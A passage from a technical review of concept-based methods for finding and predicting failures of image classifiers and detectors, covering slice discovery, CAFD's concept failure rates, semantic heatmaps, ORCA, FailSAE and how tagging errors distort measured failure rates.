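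The examples are more convincing than the totals. The ResNet-18 was about 78% accurate, so a random group of ten images has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points below that. A search through thousands of such small groups would find hundreds of weak slices even if the attributes had nothing to do with the failures. The slices also overlap. When Chen and colleagues trained the network further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on slices that shared one of those two properties also rose, from 84.0% to 86.2%, and they concluded that the slices aren't separate bugs.

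Chen and colleagues also asked whether different models have the same weak spots. For each model, they took the worst 10% of slices and measured how much the lists overlapped. The average overlap was 31% for the three classifiers, 73% for four models that estimate people's poses and 86% for four models that detect cars and pedestrians. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 10%. Chen and colleagues think detectors share the difficulties of the task itself, whereas a classifier's weaknesses depend more on its training data. That is plausible, but the classifiers also differ more from one another than the pose models do. The four pose models are different sizes of the same design, while the classifiers are a small network trained on a few thousand bears and two large models trained on text and images from the web. The low overlap among classifiers is a good reason for developers to compute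 failure rates afresh for each one instead of reusing another classifier's list.

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of guessing further weak slices. In the first, they replaced one value in each known weak slice with the most similar value of the same attribute. In the second, they gave GPT the list of attributes and asked which combinations were likely to cause errors, without telling it anything about the model. For the bears, the ResNet-18's performance was 7.6% below its overall level on the slices from the first method and 18.4% below on GPT's. For a car and pedestrian detector, the drops were 64.6% with the first method and 18.0% with GPT's slices.

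### Object detection and relations between things

Tags are harder to use with detectors because a detector may find some objects in a photograph and miss others, and a tag for the whole photograph doesn't record which object it describes. A relation between two things also often causes the failure. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify whether the person is hiding the bicycle or the bicycle is hiding the person.

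Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that lists of predefined concepts miss cases like a car behind a tree. Their solution, *VISLIX*, clusters a detector's mistakes using embeddings of both the object and its surroundings. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car. The wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the mistake. Language models then write an explanation for each mistake and a summary for the cluster. Yan and colleagues also add nearby correct detections to each cluster before measuring the detector's performance on it. This partly answers Johnson and colleagues' objection, although "nearby" still depends on distance in the embedding space.

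GH-ESD replaces the tags with whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some of these from a short description of the task and others from captions of the dataset's images. A vision-language model then checks every object against every phrase. Its score is the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no":

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

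where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. GH-ESD keeps a phrase if errors become more common as the score rises. This makes use of the fact that a bicycle can be slightly or almost completely hidden, which a yes-or-no tag can't express. "Very distant cars" failed the test because the errors showed no steady trend, and there were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide.

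The test slides a window along the sorted objects, fits a line in each window and uses the steepest slope. A window can contain as few as five objects, so a steep slope will sometimes be due to chance. The developers also tried a version based on rank correlation and statistical significance, which did about equally well and still worked with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

One benchmark contains the mistakes that four detectors made on more than 12,000 photographs. Three researchers sorted these mistakes into 21 kinds, such as missed baby faces, missed closed umbrellas and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Of the ten objects that best matched each group a method discovered, 73% belonged to the right kind with GH-ESD and 63% with HiBug2. GH-ESD got all ten right for dumpsters, but only two for strollers mistaken for bicycles.

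The difference was larger in the lists that a developer would have to read. GH-ESD produced 102 phrases, of which 74% matched one of the known kinds of mistake, and together they covered 90% of the kinds. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. Only 36% of them matched, and they covered 71%. (A language model judged the matches.)

Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge. Phrases proposed from the task description alone scored 62%, those based on the dataset's images scored 21%, and the two combined scored 73%. So a language model could predict many of the detectors' weak spots without any images, perhaps because hidden or blurred objects are hard for any detector. The benchmark probably favours such predictions because its makers replaced every mistake outside the 21 kinds with the correct answer. A method therefore gets no credit for finding a weakness that the three researchers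 overlooked.

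## Can the rates predict failures on new images?

Developers often have far more new images than they can afford to label, such as 50,000 images and a budget for labelling 500. Labelling images that the classifier gets right reveals little, so it makes sense to start with those it probably gets wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues introduced the CFR for this purpose. It is one input to CAFD (Concept-Aware Fault Detection), a model that ranks unlabelled images by how likely the classifier is to fail on them.

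CAFD found more distinct kinds of failure than five other ranking methods on all three datasets tested. But the inputs it uses besides the CFR also predict failures well, and no one has published results showing how well it would do without the CFR.

### What CAFD uses

Some of the inputs come from the classifier's output for the new image: the predicted class, the probability of each class, the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities, and the uncertainty score DeepGini. The raw scores contain some information that the probabilities don't. With two classes, scores of 9 and 7 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0, although the first pair may mean that the image strongly resembles both classes. DeepGini is calculated from the squares of the probabilities, so in principle it adds no new information. But CAFD's last step only adds up weighted inputs, so it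 can't calculate those squares itself.

Another input measures whether similar training images support the prediction. CAFD takes the classifier's internal representation of the new image, $Z_t$, finds the $K$ training images with the closest representations $Z_i$, and calculates

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{total weight of the neighbours labelled }\hat Y_t}{\text{total weight of all }K\text{ neighbours}},\qquad a_i=e^{-\lVert Z_t-Z_i\rVert^2/\tau}$$

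Here $\hat Y_t$ is the class predicted for the new image and $a_i$ is the weight of neighbour $i$. The weight falls with distance, and $\tau$ controls how quickly. If the classifier predicts "wolf" and the three nearest training images are a wolf, a dog and another wolf, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the support for "wolf" is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Finally, CAFD uses the aligner to tag the new image with ten concepts and looks up their CFRs. It keeps the CFRs in order of the concepts' closeness to the image, so it can learn to give the closest concept more weight than the tenth. After the lookup, CAFD no longer uses the concepts' names, so two concepts with a CFR of 20% are interchangeable.

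Logistic regression turns all these inputs $x_j$ into a probability of failure:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_0+\sum_j w_j x_j$$

The weights $w_j$ come from the classifier's training images, for which the developer already knows which predictions were wrong. Here is a simplified version with three inputs and invented weights, $z=-2+4\times\text{DeepGini}-2\times\text{support}+10\times\text{average CFR}$:

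| | Dog in snow, predicted "wolf" | Dog on grass, predicted "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DeepGini | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Support from neighbours | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average CFR of the tags | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Estimated probability of failure | 63% | 20% |

DeepGini alone would rank the dog on grass first because the classifier is less sure about it, but using all three inputs ranks the dog in the snow first.

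Because $z$ is a simple sum, CAFD can't learn that certain concepts are much worse together than separately, as Rezaei and colleagues found for black apes hanging from branches. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried random forests and neural networks, which can learn such combinations. They chose logistic regression because it consistently performed well and was fast.

### The fault detection rate

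Many failures can have the same cause, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count faults instead of individual failures. A fault is a cluster of failures that presumably share a root cause. To find the clusters, they use an older image network to extract visual features from every misclassified training and test image, then group images with similar features. This gives 319 faults for CIFAR-10, 690 for CIFAR-100 and 5,801 for ImageNet. A selection of images detects a fault if it includes at least one image from that cluster.

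The fault detection rate of a selection $T$ is

$$\text{FDR}(T)=\frac{|F_T|}{\min(b,|F|)}$$

where $|F_T|$ is the number of faults that the selection detects, $|F|$ is the total number of faults, and $b$ is the budget, the number of images that people will label. (The abbreviation has nothing to do with the false discovery rate.) Each image can reveal at most one fault, so the denominator is the most that $b$ images could possibly detect. It grows with the budget until it reaches the total number of faults. The rate can therefore fall while the number of detected faults rises, as CAFD's results on CIFAR-10 show:

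| Images labelled | Most faults possible | Fault detection rate | Faults detected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.57 | 171 |
| 500 | 319 | 0.73 | 233 |
| 1,000 | 319 | 0.96 | 306 |

Going from 100 to 300 images triples the denominator but adds only 96 faults, because many of the extra images repeat a known fault or aren't failures. Beyond 319 images the denominator stays the same, so the rate can only rise. The rate is therefore useful for comparing methods at the same budget, but not for comparing budgets.

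The measured variety of failures also depends on the clusters. Failures that look alike may have different causes, and Johnson and colleagues' study gives reason not to read too much into such groups. Still, every method in the comparison is evaluated on the same clusters, so even imperfect clusters can be used to measure how varied the detected failures are.

### Results against five other methods

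Three of the competing methods use only the class probabilities: DeepGini, one minus the highest probability, and the margin between the two highest. DATIS divides the neighbours' support for the strongest rival class by their support for the predicted class. RTS sorts images into suspicious, probably correct and noisy ones, then picks a varied selection, starting with the suspicious ones. These are the fault detection rates when people label 1% of the test images, which is 100 images for each CIFAR dataset and 500 for ImageNet:

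| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFD | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DATIS | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| DeepGini | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| One minus highest probability | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| RTS | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Margin | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

CAFD leads the runner-up by 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet. It found about 7 more faults than the runner-up among 100 images on CIFAR-10, 10 more among 100 on CIFAR-100, and 25 more among 500 on ImageNet. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report these gains as 22%, 31% and 21% because they divide each lead by the gap between the runner-up's score and a perfect score. For CIFAR-10, that is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 22%.

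Measuring gains this way makes small differences look large when both scores are high. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, CAFD scored 0.96 and DATIS 0.92, which counts as a 50% improvement. The average improvement over all three datasets and six budgets is 18.3% by this measure, but only 4.8 percentage points. The smallest lead was one percentage point, with 300 images from CIFAR-10, or about 171 faults against 168.

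CAFD came first in all 18 comparisons, while second place went to DATIS, DeepGini or the highest-probability score, depending on the dataset and budget. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, CAFD always led by 5 to 7 points. Significance tests favoured CAFD over each competitor, but they probably compare results across budgets, and those results overlap because the images chosen at a 3% budget include all those chosen at 1%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested one classifier per dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the lead would change with another training run.

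Even the simple scores do far better than chance. If a classifier is 95% accurate, 100 randomly chosen images contain about five failures, so their fault detection rate is at most 0.05. A developer who uses DeepGini therefore gets most of the benefit without using concepts and with almost no extra computation.

CAFD's running time is unlikely to deter anyone. It took 840 seconds to rank ImageNet's 50,000 test images, compared with 105 seconds for DeepGini, 1,321 for DATIS and 29 hours for RTS. On CIFAR-10 it took 8.4 seconds and DeepGini took 3.5. These times exclude the one-off work of computing the inputs for every training image and fitting the regression. If a person takes ten seconds to label an image, labelling 500 takes about 83 minutes, so 12 more minutes of computing than DeepGini seems reasonable for finding 25 more faults.

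### How much does the CFR contribute?

The most direct test would be to refit the regression without the ten CFRs and compare the results. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared combinations of inputs while developing CAFD, and report that leaving out any input derived from the classifier's output made CAFD noticeably worse. But they don't publish a score for CAFD without the CFRs.

Their evidence for the CFR's importance is the size of the regression's weights. The CFRs and the neighbours' support had the largest weights, followed by the inputs from the classifier's output. They report this ranking but not the weights. Two other measures of importance agreed, but neither is really independent of the weights. One removes the least important inputs step by step, and the other, the odds ratio, is $e^{w_j}$.

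A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because the inputs can have different ranges. Suppose the CFRs for a very accurate classifier range from 0 to 0.02 and DeepGini ranges from 0 to 0.8. A weight of 20 on a CFR then changes $z$ by at most 0.4, while a weight of 2 on DeepGini changes it by up to 1.6. Putting all inputs on the same scale first would avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

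The inputs may also reveal whether the classifier fails on a training image during fitting, because each training image counts towards the CFRs of its own tags. If a concept tags only one image, its CFR records whether the classifier fails on that image. The regression could therefore learn to rely on the CFRs more than it should for new images. The neighbours' support has a similar problem, because the training image closest to any training image is the image itself, unless the software excludes it. These two inputs have the largest weights, which is a reason not to read much into the weights. This risk doesn't undermine the results on test images, and CAFD might even do better if each image were left out of its own CFRs.

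The test results don't settle the question either, because CAFD combines the information used by DeepGini and DATIS, and that combination might beat both of them without any concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also don't list the concepts with the highest CFRs, so we can't tell whether these are mostly settings like snow or just names of difficult classes. Class names would add little, since the regression already includes the predicted class.

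An older result suggests that the gain from concepts could be modest. Bansal and colleagues' specification sheets predicted failures slightly better than the classifier's confidence did for faces, and no better for animals. But their attributes came from people and were far fewer than the concepts used here.

### Semantic heatmaps

Hu and colleagues also try to predict failures from concepts, but they use their pairwise comparisons, such as "wheels > tail" (the image is closer to "wheels" than to "tail"). Their 18 concepts give a grid of 324 comparisons. For a single image, each cell is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. For a group of images, each cell contains the share of images for which the comparison is true, and they call this grid a semantic heatmap. A differential heatmap shows how far two groups differ in each cell.

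The heatmaps were computed on 5,000 held-out images from RIVAL10, so they didn't have to rely on training failures. The classifier was 96.73% accurate and failed on 163 of these images.

A heatmap shows how often a comparison between concepts is true among correctly classified or misclassified images. A failure rate is the share of images that are misclassified when the comparison is true, or when it is false. Suppose that "wheels > tail" is true for 450 of 474 correctly classified trucks and for 5 of 8 misclassified ones. The differential heatmap shows a gap of 32 percentage points (95% against 63%). In the same data, the failure rate is 3 in 27, or 11%, when the comparison is false, and 5 in 455, or 1%, when it is true. A large gap in the heatmap can go with a fairly low failure rate if failures are rare.

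### Is the representation wrong, or the final decision?

Hu and colleagues first divide the failures by where in the network they arise. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a head, which picks a class from that representation. When CLIP correctly classifies an image that the classifier got wrong, they attribute the error to the encoder if the aligner's output is closest to a wrong class name, and to the head if it is closest to the right one.

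CLIP was right on 145 of the 163 failures. Of these 145, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were head errors. For one picture of a ship, for example, the class name closest to the aligner's output was "frog", which makes this an encoder error. For another, the closest class name was "ship" but the classifier predicted "dog", which makes this a head error.

To check the method, they damaged the network by randomising the weights of a few neurons. When the damage was spread throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When the damage was in the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method was much less reliable when they damaged only one block of layers in the encoder. It attributed 3,064 errors to the head, which was intact, and only 1,183 to the encoder. Some of the 84 head errors could therefore be encoder errors. Some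 encoder errors could also be head errors, because an imperfect aligner can distort a good representation.

If the representation of a misclassified ship still looks like a ship, its concepts will probably look normal too, so comparing concepts gives little warning of the failure. Hu and colleagues found that 58% of the failures they could classify were of this kind.

### What differed in the misclassified trucks

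The main example is trucks. The classifier labelled 474 of 502 truck images correctly. CLIP recognised 22 of the 28 it misclassified, and of those 22, 8 were encoder errors and 14 were head errors.

Ten of the comparisons relevant to trucks differed by 25 to 45 percentage points between the encoder errors and the correctly classified trucks. Four involve wheels, including "wheels > tail" and "wheels > wings", and four involve text, such as "text > horns". For the head errors, only two comparisons differed by more than 20 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the classifier has particular trouble with trucks when it has to process wheels or text.

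That conclusion is based on eight images, so each image changes a share by 12.5 percentage points, and a gap of 25 points is about two trucks. With 324 comparisons, a few such gaps could easily arise by chance. Text was also a weak concept in the correctly classified trucks, where comparisons like "text > tail" were often false.

Hu and colleagues also point out that the average difference over all 324 comparisons was larger for encoder errors (0.115) than for head errors (0.077), as one would expect if only the encoder errors have faulty representations. But there were only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors, and smaller groups vary more by chance. If both groups were random samples of trucks, the average difference would still be about 1.3 times as large for the smaller group. The observed ratio is 1.5, so group size could explain most of the gap.

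### Using heatmaps to flag failures

To flag failures on new images, Hu and colleagues build two heatmaps for each predicted class, one from correct predictions and one from wrong ones. They set each cell to 1 if the comparison is true for at least 60% of the images, and to 0 otherwise. They compare the new image's grid with both heatmaps, measuring similarity by dividing the number of comparisons that are true in both grids by the number that are true in at least one. They flag the image if its grid is more similar to the heatmap of wrong predictions.

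Three-quarters of the held-out images were used to build the heatmaps and the rest for testing. There were 163 failures in total, so the test set has only about 40, or four per class.

The published results are inconsistent. The share of failures flagged is between 50% and 100% for each of the ten classes, including 80% for trucks and 75% for dogs, and the simple average is 74%. The same table lists a total of 16.3%, which is impossible if the total pools the classes, because it would have to be at least as high as the lowest class's share. The introduction gives a third figure, a detection accuracy of about 80%.

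The figures for correct predictions are also inconsistent. The method left 95.1% of correct predictions unflagged overall, but the average over the classes is only 72%, with a low of 7.7% for horses and similar animals. In the table's other columns, for deliberately altered images, the totals are close to the class averages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low total for failures to the small number of failures available, so that total probably isn't a misprint. They may have calculated it with one pair of heatmaps for all classes. The discrepancy appears in the preprint's only version.

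The method would raise too many false alarms on either set of figures. If the classifier got 33 of 1,000 new images wrong, the method would flag about 24 of those failures and 269 correct predictions using the class averages, so about 8% of the flagged images would be failures. Using the totals, it would flag about 5 failures and 47 correct predictions, so about 10% would be failures. Both are better than the 3% from choosing images at random, but a person would still have to check around ten flagged images to find one failure.

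Heatmaps did better at detecting images altered slightly to fool the classifier. For one common attack that made the classifier fail on every image, the method flagged 68% of the altered images and 21% of the unaltered ones. About 93% of the errors from this attack were encoder errors, which may explain why the concepts were more informative. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes semantic heatmaps as part of a toolkit for checking safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, but it reports no new detection results.

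Abbasishahkoo and colleagues object that heatmaps don't scale. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of concepts, so 5,000 concepts would need a grid of 25 million cells for each class. The CFR needs 5,000 numbers in all. Hu and colleagues' short list of concepts keeps the grid small, but the list has to include whatever causes the failures.

### Scoring the concepts in a single image

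Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, look for warning signs in a new image's concepts without calculating any failure rates. They use CLIP itself as the classifier. Their method, ORCA, gives every class its own list of $K$ concepts. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten per class from a language model's suggestions. CLIP then ranks all 100 concepts by similarity to the image. If the image clearly shows a ship, the top ten should all be ship concepts.

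In the simplest version, ORCA predicts the class with the most concepts in the top $K$, and its confidence is the fraction of those $K$ concepts that belong to the class. If five of the top ten belong to "automobile", three to "truck" and two to "ship", the prediction is "automobile" with a confidence of 0.5. A second version gives more weight to concepts near the top. For one image of a ship near a road, CLIP's ordinary class probability for "automobile" is high, but ORCA's confidence is much lower because the truck concepts "cargo area" and "trailer" also rank high.

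ORCA needs no record of past failures, which is useful when there are few labelled images. But it can only detect failures when an image matches concepts from different classes. If a dog in the snow matches only wolf concepts, ORCA will assign full confidence to the wrong answer, whereas a high CFR for "snow" could still flag the image as a likely failure.

The gains over ordinary confidence are small on everyday photographs. Nguyen and colleagues measure how often a correctly classified image gets a higher confidence than a misclassified one, where 50% is guessing. With one version of CLIP on ImageNet, the weighted version of ORCA scored 80.9% and CLIP's highest class probability scored 79.4%. Averaging each class's concept scores and taking the highest probability scored 80.8%, so ORCA's ranking added almost nothing on this measure.

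They also set the confidence threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, and count how many failures also pass. Most failures still went unnoticed, but fewer than with CLIP's highest class probability. The share fell from 73% to 69% on ImageNet with the simple version of ORCA, and from 80% to 71% on satellite images of land use with the weighted version.

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses concepts that nobody chose in advance. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal representation of an image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned list of 49,152. Some of these patterns correspond to things a person can name, such as an acoustic guitar or a pool table. FailSAE feeds the 300 strongest patterns in an image to a small neural network, which predicts whether CLIP's answer is right. Like CAFD, it learns from past failures, but it bases its prediction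 on the strength of each pattern in the new image instead of a failure rate for each concept.

Ma and colleagues report the comparison that is missing for CAFD. They trained the same kind of predictor directly on CLIP's representation, without the sparse autoencoder. The figures below are again the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a failure:

| Dataset | ORCA (weighted) | Predictor without concepts | FailSAE |
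|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 77.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 68.2% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet | 60.5% | 64.6% | 81.4% |

Breaking the representation into patterns helped a great deal. The comparison with ORCA is less fair because the test images include blurred, noisy and deliberately altered pictures, and FailSAE had trained on the same kinds of changes, while ORCA has no training at all. Ma and colleagues also leave out CLIP's ordinary confidence, which did almost as well as ORCA in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

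The patterns active in CLIP change when it fails. Of the 1,000 patterns most often active in correctly classified images, 703 were specific to a class. For ordinary failures, 586 were, and more of the patterns were ambiguous or related to style. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in models that outline tumours on scans, with fewer and weaker active patterns when a model failed.

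Such patterns can be good predictors and still be of little use to a developer who wants to fix the classifier. A developer can collect more pictures of dogs in the snow, but would have a hard time collecting pictures to match a pattern with no clear concept behind it. *FailSAE* examined the 2,458 patterns with the highest average strength and found a consistent class-related concept in only about a quarter. One pattern became prominent when CLIP failed on corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, but the images in which it is strongest share only a visual style.

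## How do errors in the tags distort the rates?

A concept-level failure rate counts the images that carry a tag, and some of those images don't show the concept. Take 10,000 images, 200 of which (2%) show a sled. The classifier fails on 40% of the sled pictures and on 10% of the others. The tagger finds 80% of the sleds and wrongly tags 5% of the images without one. That sounds respectable, but 5% of 9,800 is 490, so the false alarms outnumber the 160 correct tags by three to one:

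| | Images | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "sled", with a sled | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Tagged "sled", without a sled | 490 | 49 | 10% |
| All images tagged "sled" | 650 | 113 | 17% |
| All other images | 9,350 | 947 | 10% |

The tag's precision is about 25%, and a true failure rate of 40% appears as 17%.

### Errors unrelated to failure

The example assumes that tag errors have nothing to do with failures: the classifier does as badly on the sleds that the tagger missed as on those it found. The observed rate is then a weighted average of two true rates:

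$$f_T = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

Here $f_T$ is the failure rate among tagged images, $p$ is the precision, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the true failure rates for images with and without the concept. For the sleds, $f_T$ is 0.246 × 40% + 0.754 × 10% = 17.4%.

False alarms pull the rate of tagged images towards the rate without the concept. Missed sleds slightly raise the rate of the untagged images. The observed gap between the two groups is

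$$f_T - f_U = (p+q-1)(r_1-r_0)$$

where $f_U$ is the failure rate among untagged images and $q$ is the share of untagged images that really lack the concept, 99.6% in this case. A gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to about 7. As long as the tagger does better than chance, errors of this kind make a weak spot look milder, but they can't create one.

A larger dataset would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. For 113 failures in 650 images, the 95% Wilson interval is 15% to 20%, well below the true rate of 40%.

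Rare concepts suffer most. With the same tagger and the same true rates, the result depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Images with the concept | Precision | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 34% |
| 2% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 11% |

This can reverse a ranking. A concept that appears in 20% of images and has a true failure rate of only 20% would have an observed rate of 18% and rank above "sled".

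Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped yes-or-no concept labels at random to study how such noise affects training. At a flip rate of 40%, most concepts in a set of bird photographs ended up tagged in about 2,000 images each, however rare they had been. Even a 10% flip rate can make most of a rare concept's tags false. If a concept appears in 100 of 4,800 images, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90 correct tags and adds 470 false ones, for a precision of 16%.

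Missed images do less harm in this case. If a tagger gives no false alarms but misses half the sled images at random, the rate is still right, though it is based on half as many images.

### When the same images defeat the tagger and the classifier

Misses are more serious when they aren't random. Suppose again that the classifier fails on 80 of 200 sled images, a rate of 40%. This time the tagger gives no false alarms and finds every sled in the images the classifier gets right, but it misses the sled in half of the images the classifier gets wrong. The observed rate is then 40 failures in 160 images, or 25%. The tagger's precision is 100% and its recall is 80%, but these figures don't show that the observed rate is too low. If the tagger had instead missed 40 images that the classifier got right, precision and recall would be the same, but the observed rate would be 50%.

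The lower figure is more likely, because blur, poor light and odd angles make everything in a picture harder to recognise. If a dog is far away and half hidden by a snowdrift, the classifier may mistake it for a wolf and the tagger may miss its collar. The two networks may also have been trained on similar photographs and so have trouble with the same unusual ones.

False alarms can also be more common on images the classifier gets wrong, which can make a harmless concept look like a weak spot. Suppose fog does no harm, and the classifier fails on 20 of 200 foggy pictures. If the tagger also mislabels 100 blurred pictures as foggy, and the classifier fails on 50 of those, the measured failure rate for "fog" rises from 10% to 23%.

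In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to label attributes such as age and clothing colour, and report that the tested models' errors were not always independent of CLIP's labelling errors. They also cite earlier tests in which CLIP recognised gender, age and skin colour well in celebrity portraits but did worse with pedestrians in street scenes, who are often partly hidden, poorly lit or in complex poses. These conditions also make pedestrians harder to detect.

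The tagger's precision and recall limit how far off the rates can be. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, studied comparisons between two groups when a model supplies one of the variables, much as a tagger supplies "snow" when a developer compares dogs and wolves in snow. If the tag's precision and recall are both at least 90% within each class, the measured difference between the classes is off by at most 20 percentage points, however the errors are distributed. By the same reasoning, a single rate is off by at most 10 points. In the paper's simulations, the errors reached the worst case only when the researchers assumed nothing about how the variables were related. The bound is of little use for the sled tagger, because its precision of 25% allows an error of up to 75 points.

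### How often are the tags right?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels of three vision-language models with reference labels. It uses 39 concepts for celebrity faces, 112 for birds and 42 for Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The models include Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a text description, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

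| Tagger | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall | Shapes3d: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% | 13% / 13% |

These are macro averages, which usually means that "present" and "absent" count equally. On that reading, guessing gives a recall of 50% for a yes-or-no concept, and CLIP is barely better than guessing on birds. The macro precision is then the average of $p$ and $q$, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the factor by which tag errors shrink a gap in failure rates. If the errors were unrelated to failure, a gap of 30 points between birds with and without a concept would appear as about 2 points with CLIP's tags and 28 with Grounding DINO's. For faces it would be about 5 points with CLIP and 11 with LLaVA. (The calculation doesn't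 suit Shapes3d, where the 42 concepts are values of five properties and guessing scores much lower.)

CLIP's results are poor wherever one draws the line between "present" and "absent". *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses CLIP's similarity scores directly. An image with a concept scored higher than one without it 66% of the time, for both faces and birds, where guessing would give 50%. Moayeri and colleagues found a higher figure, about 80%, for attributes such as wheels and ears, perhaps because details like the colour of a bird's breast are harder.

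Scores were even lower on specialist images. On photographs of skin lesions, with seven types of lesion as the concepts, the same method scored 57% and one based on Grounding DINO scored 50%. Failure rates computed from such tags would be roughly average for every concept, because the tags would sort the images almost at random.

The human labels in such audits also contain errors. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines the bird dataset, in which a single crowd worker labelled each image. It describes the labels as noisy and reports that classifiers given only the human concept labels of each image named the right species about 37% of the time. Such noise can make a good tagger look bad. Suppose annotators overlook 10% of the 200 sleds and wrongly report a sled in 1% of the other 9,800 images. A perfect tagger would then have a measured precision of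 90% and a measured recall of only 65%.

In a small check of the tags behind PRIME, Rezaei and colleagues compared the output of Recognize Anything with human judgement on 100 random butterfly pictures from Living17. They covered 55 tags, including "flower", "gravel" and "purple", and found an average precision of 86.85% and an average recall of 81.85%. These are good figures for a general-purpose tagger, but PRIME's descriptions often combine several tags. If errors on different tags were independent, all three tags would be right for only about 66% of the images in a three-tag group, and about 45% of the images that belong in the group would be left out.

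The check is also limited because it used butterflies. The classifier was right on almost 100% of them, so there were hardly any failures on which to test whether the tagger errs more often when the classifier is wrong. A check on foxes or wolves, where the classifier failed on 16–18% of the pictures, would have been more informative.

### Where the errors come from

Some of the CFR's tagging errors arise because every image gets exactly ten tags. An image that shows only four concepts on the list must get at least six wrong tags, and one that shows 25 must be missing at least 15. By checking tags manually, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues could only find a compromise between wrong and missing tags.

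Synonyms can take up several of an image's ten tags and push out other concepts, and this happens more in some images than in others. Suppose the classifier gets 40 of 100 dogs in snow wrong and 10 of 100 wolves in snow wrong, so the true failure rate for snow is 25%. If "snow" makes the top ten for 40% of the dogs and 90% of the wolves, the observed rate is 25 failures in 130 images, or 19%. A developer would have to merge synonyms before choosing the top ten, because merging them afterwards would combine their counts without restoring the tags they had pushed out.

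A tagger may also infer a concept from its usual surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid one region of a picture at a time from CLIP and measured how much this weakened the match with a class name. In one picture, CLIP correctly recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but relied on the water around it. In another, a grassy field led CLIP to answer "croquet ball".

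On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between similar-looking things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. They used GPT-4o to judge which classes look alike. The background may cause a larger share of errors in tagging, because they tested CLIP on naming the main object, while a tagger also has to detect things like a leash or a sled. For small objects, the surroundings may be the strongest clue. When they used an image-editing model to give objects from 33 classes new backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average and by more than 50 for three of the classes. Flaws in the edited pictures may account for some of that drop.

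When the tagger confuses similar things, it distorts failure rates because the classifier tends to confuse them too. Suppose the classifier fails on 5 of 100 wolves. The tagger also puts "wolf" on 20 huskies, and the classifier mistakes 15 of these for wolves. The failure rate for "wolf" rises from 5% to 17% (20 of 120), although all the extra failures are on huskies.

CLIP's score for one concept can also reflect other concepts. Debole and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each concept score carries information about that concept alone. For faces, a model trained on the reference labels scored 0.74, while CLIP's similarity scores reached 0.28. A failure rate for "goatee" based on such tags may partly measure errors on men's faces in general.

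An attribute tag can describe something in the image other than the object being classified. For this reason, Rezaei and colleagues chose not to have a language model turn PRIME's tags into sentences when comparing descriptions. Given "fox" and "white", it might write "a white fox" when the white thing is a fence. A developer can make the same mistake by treating the failure rate for foxes tagged "white" as the rate for white foxes. Suppose only 30 of 100 foxes tagged "white" are white. If the classifier fails on 18 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70, the failure rate is 25% for the tag but 60% for white foxes.

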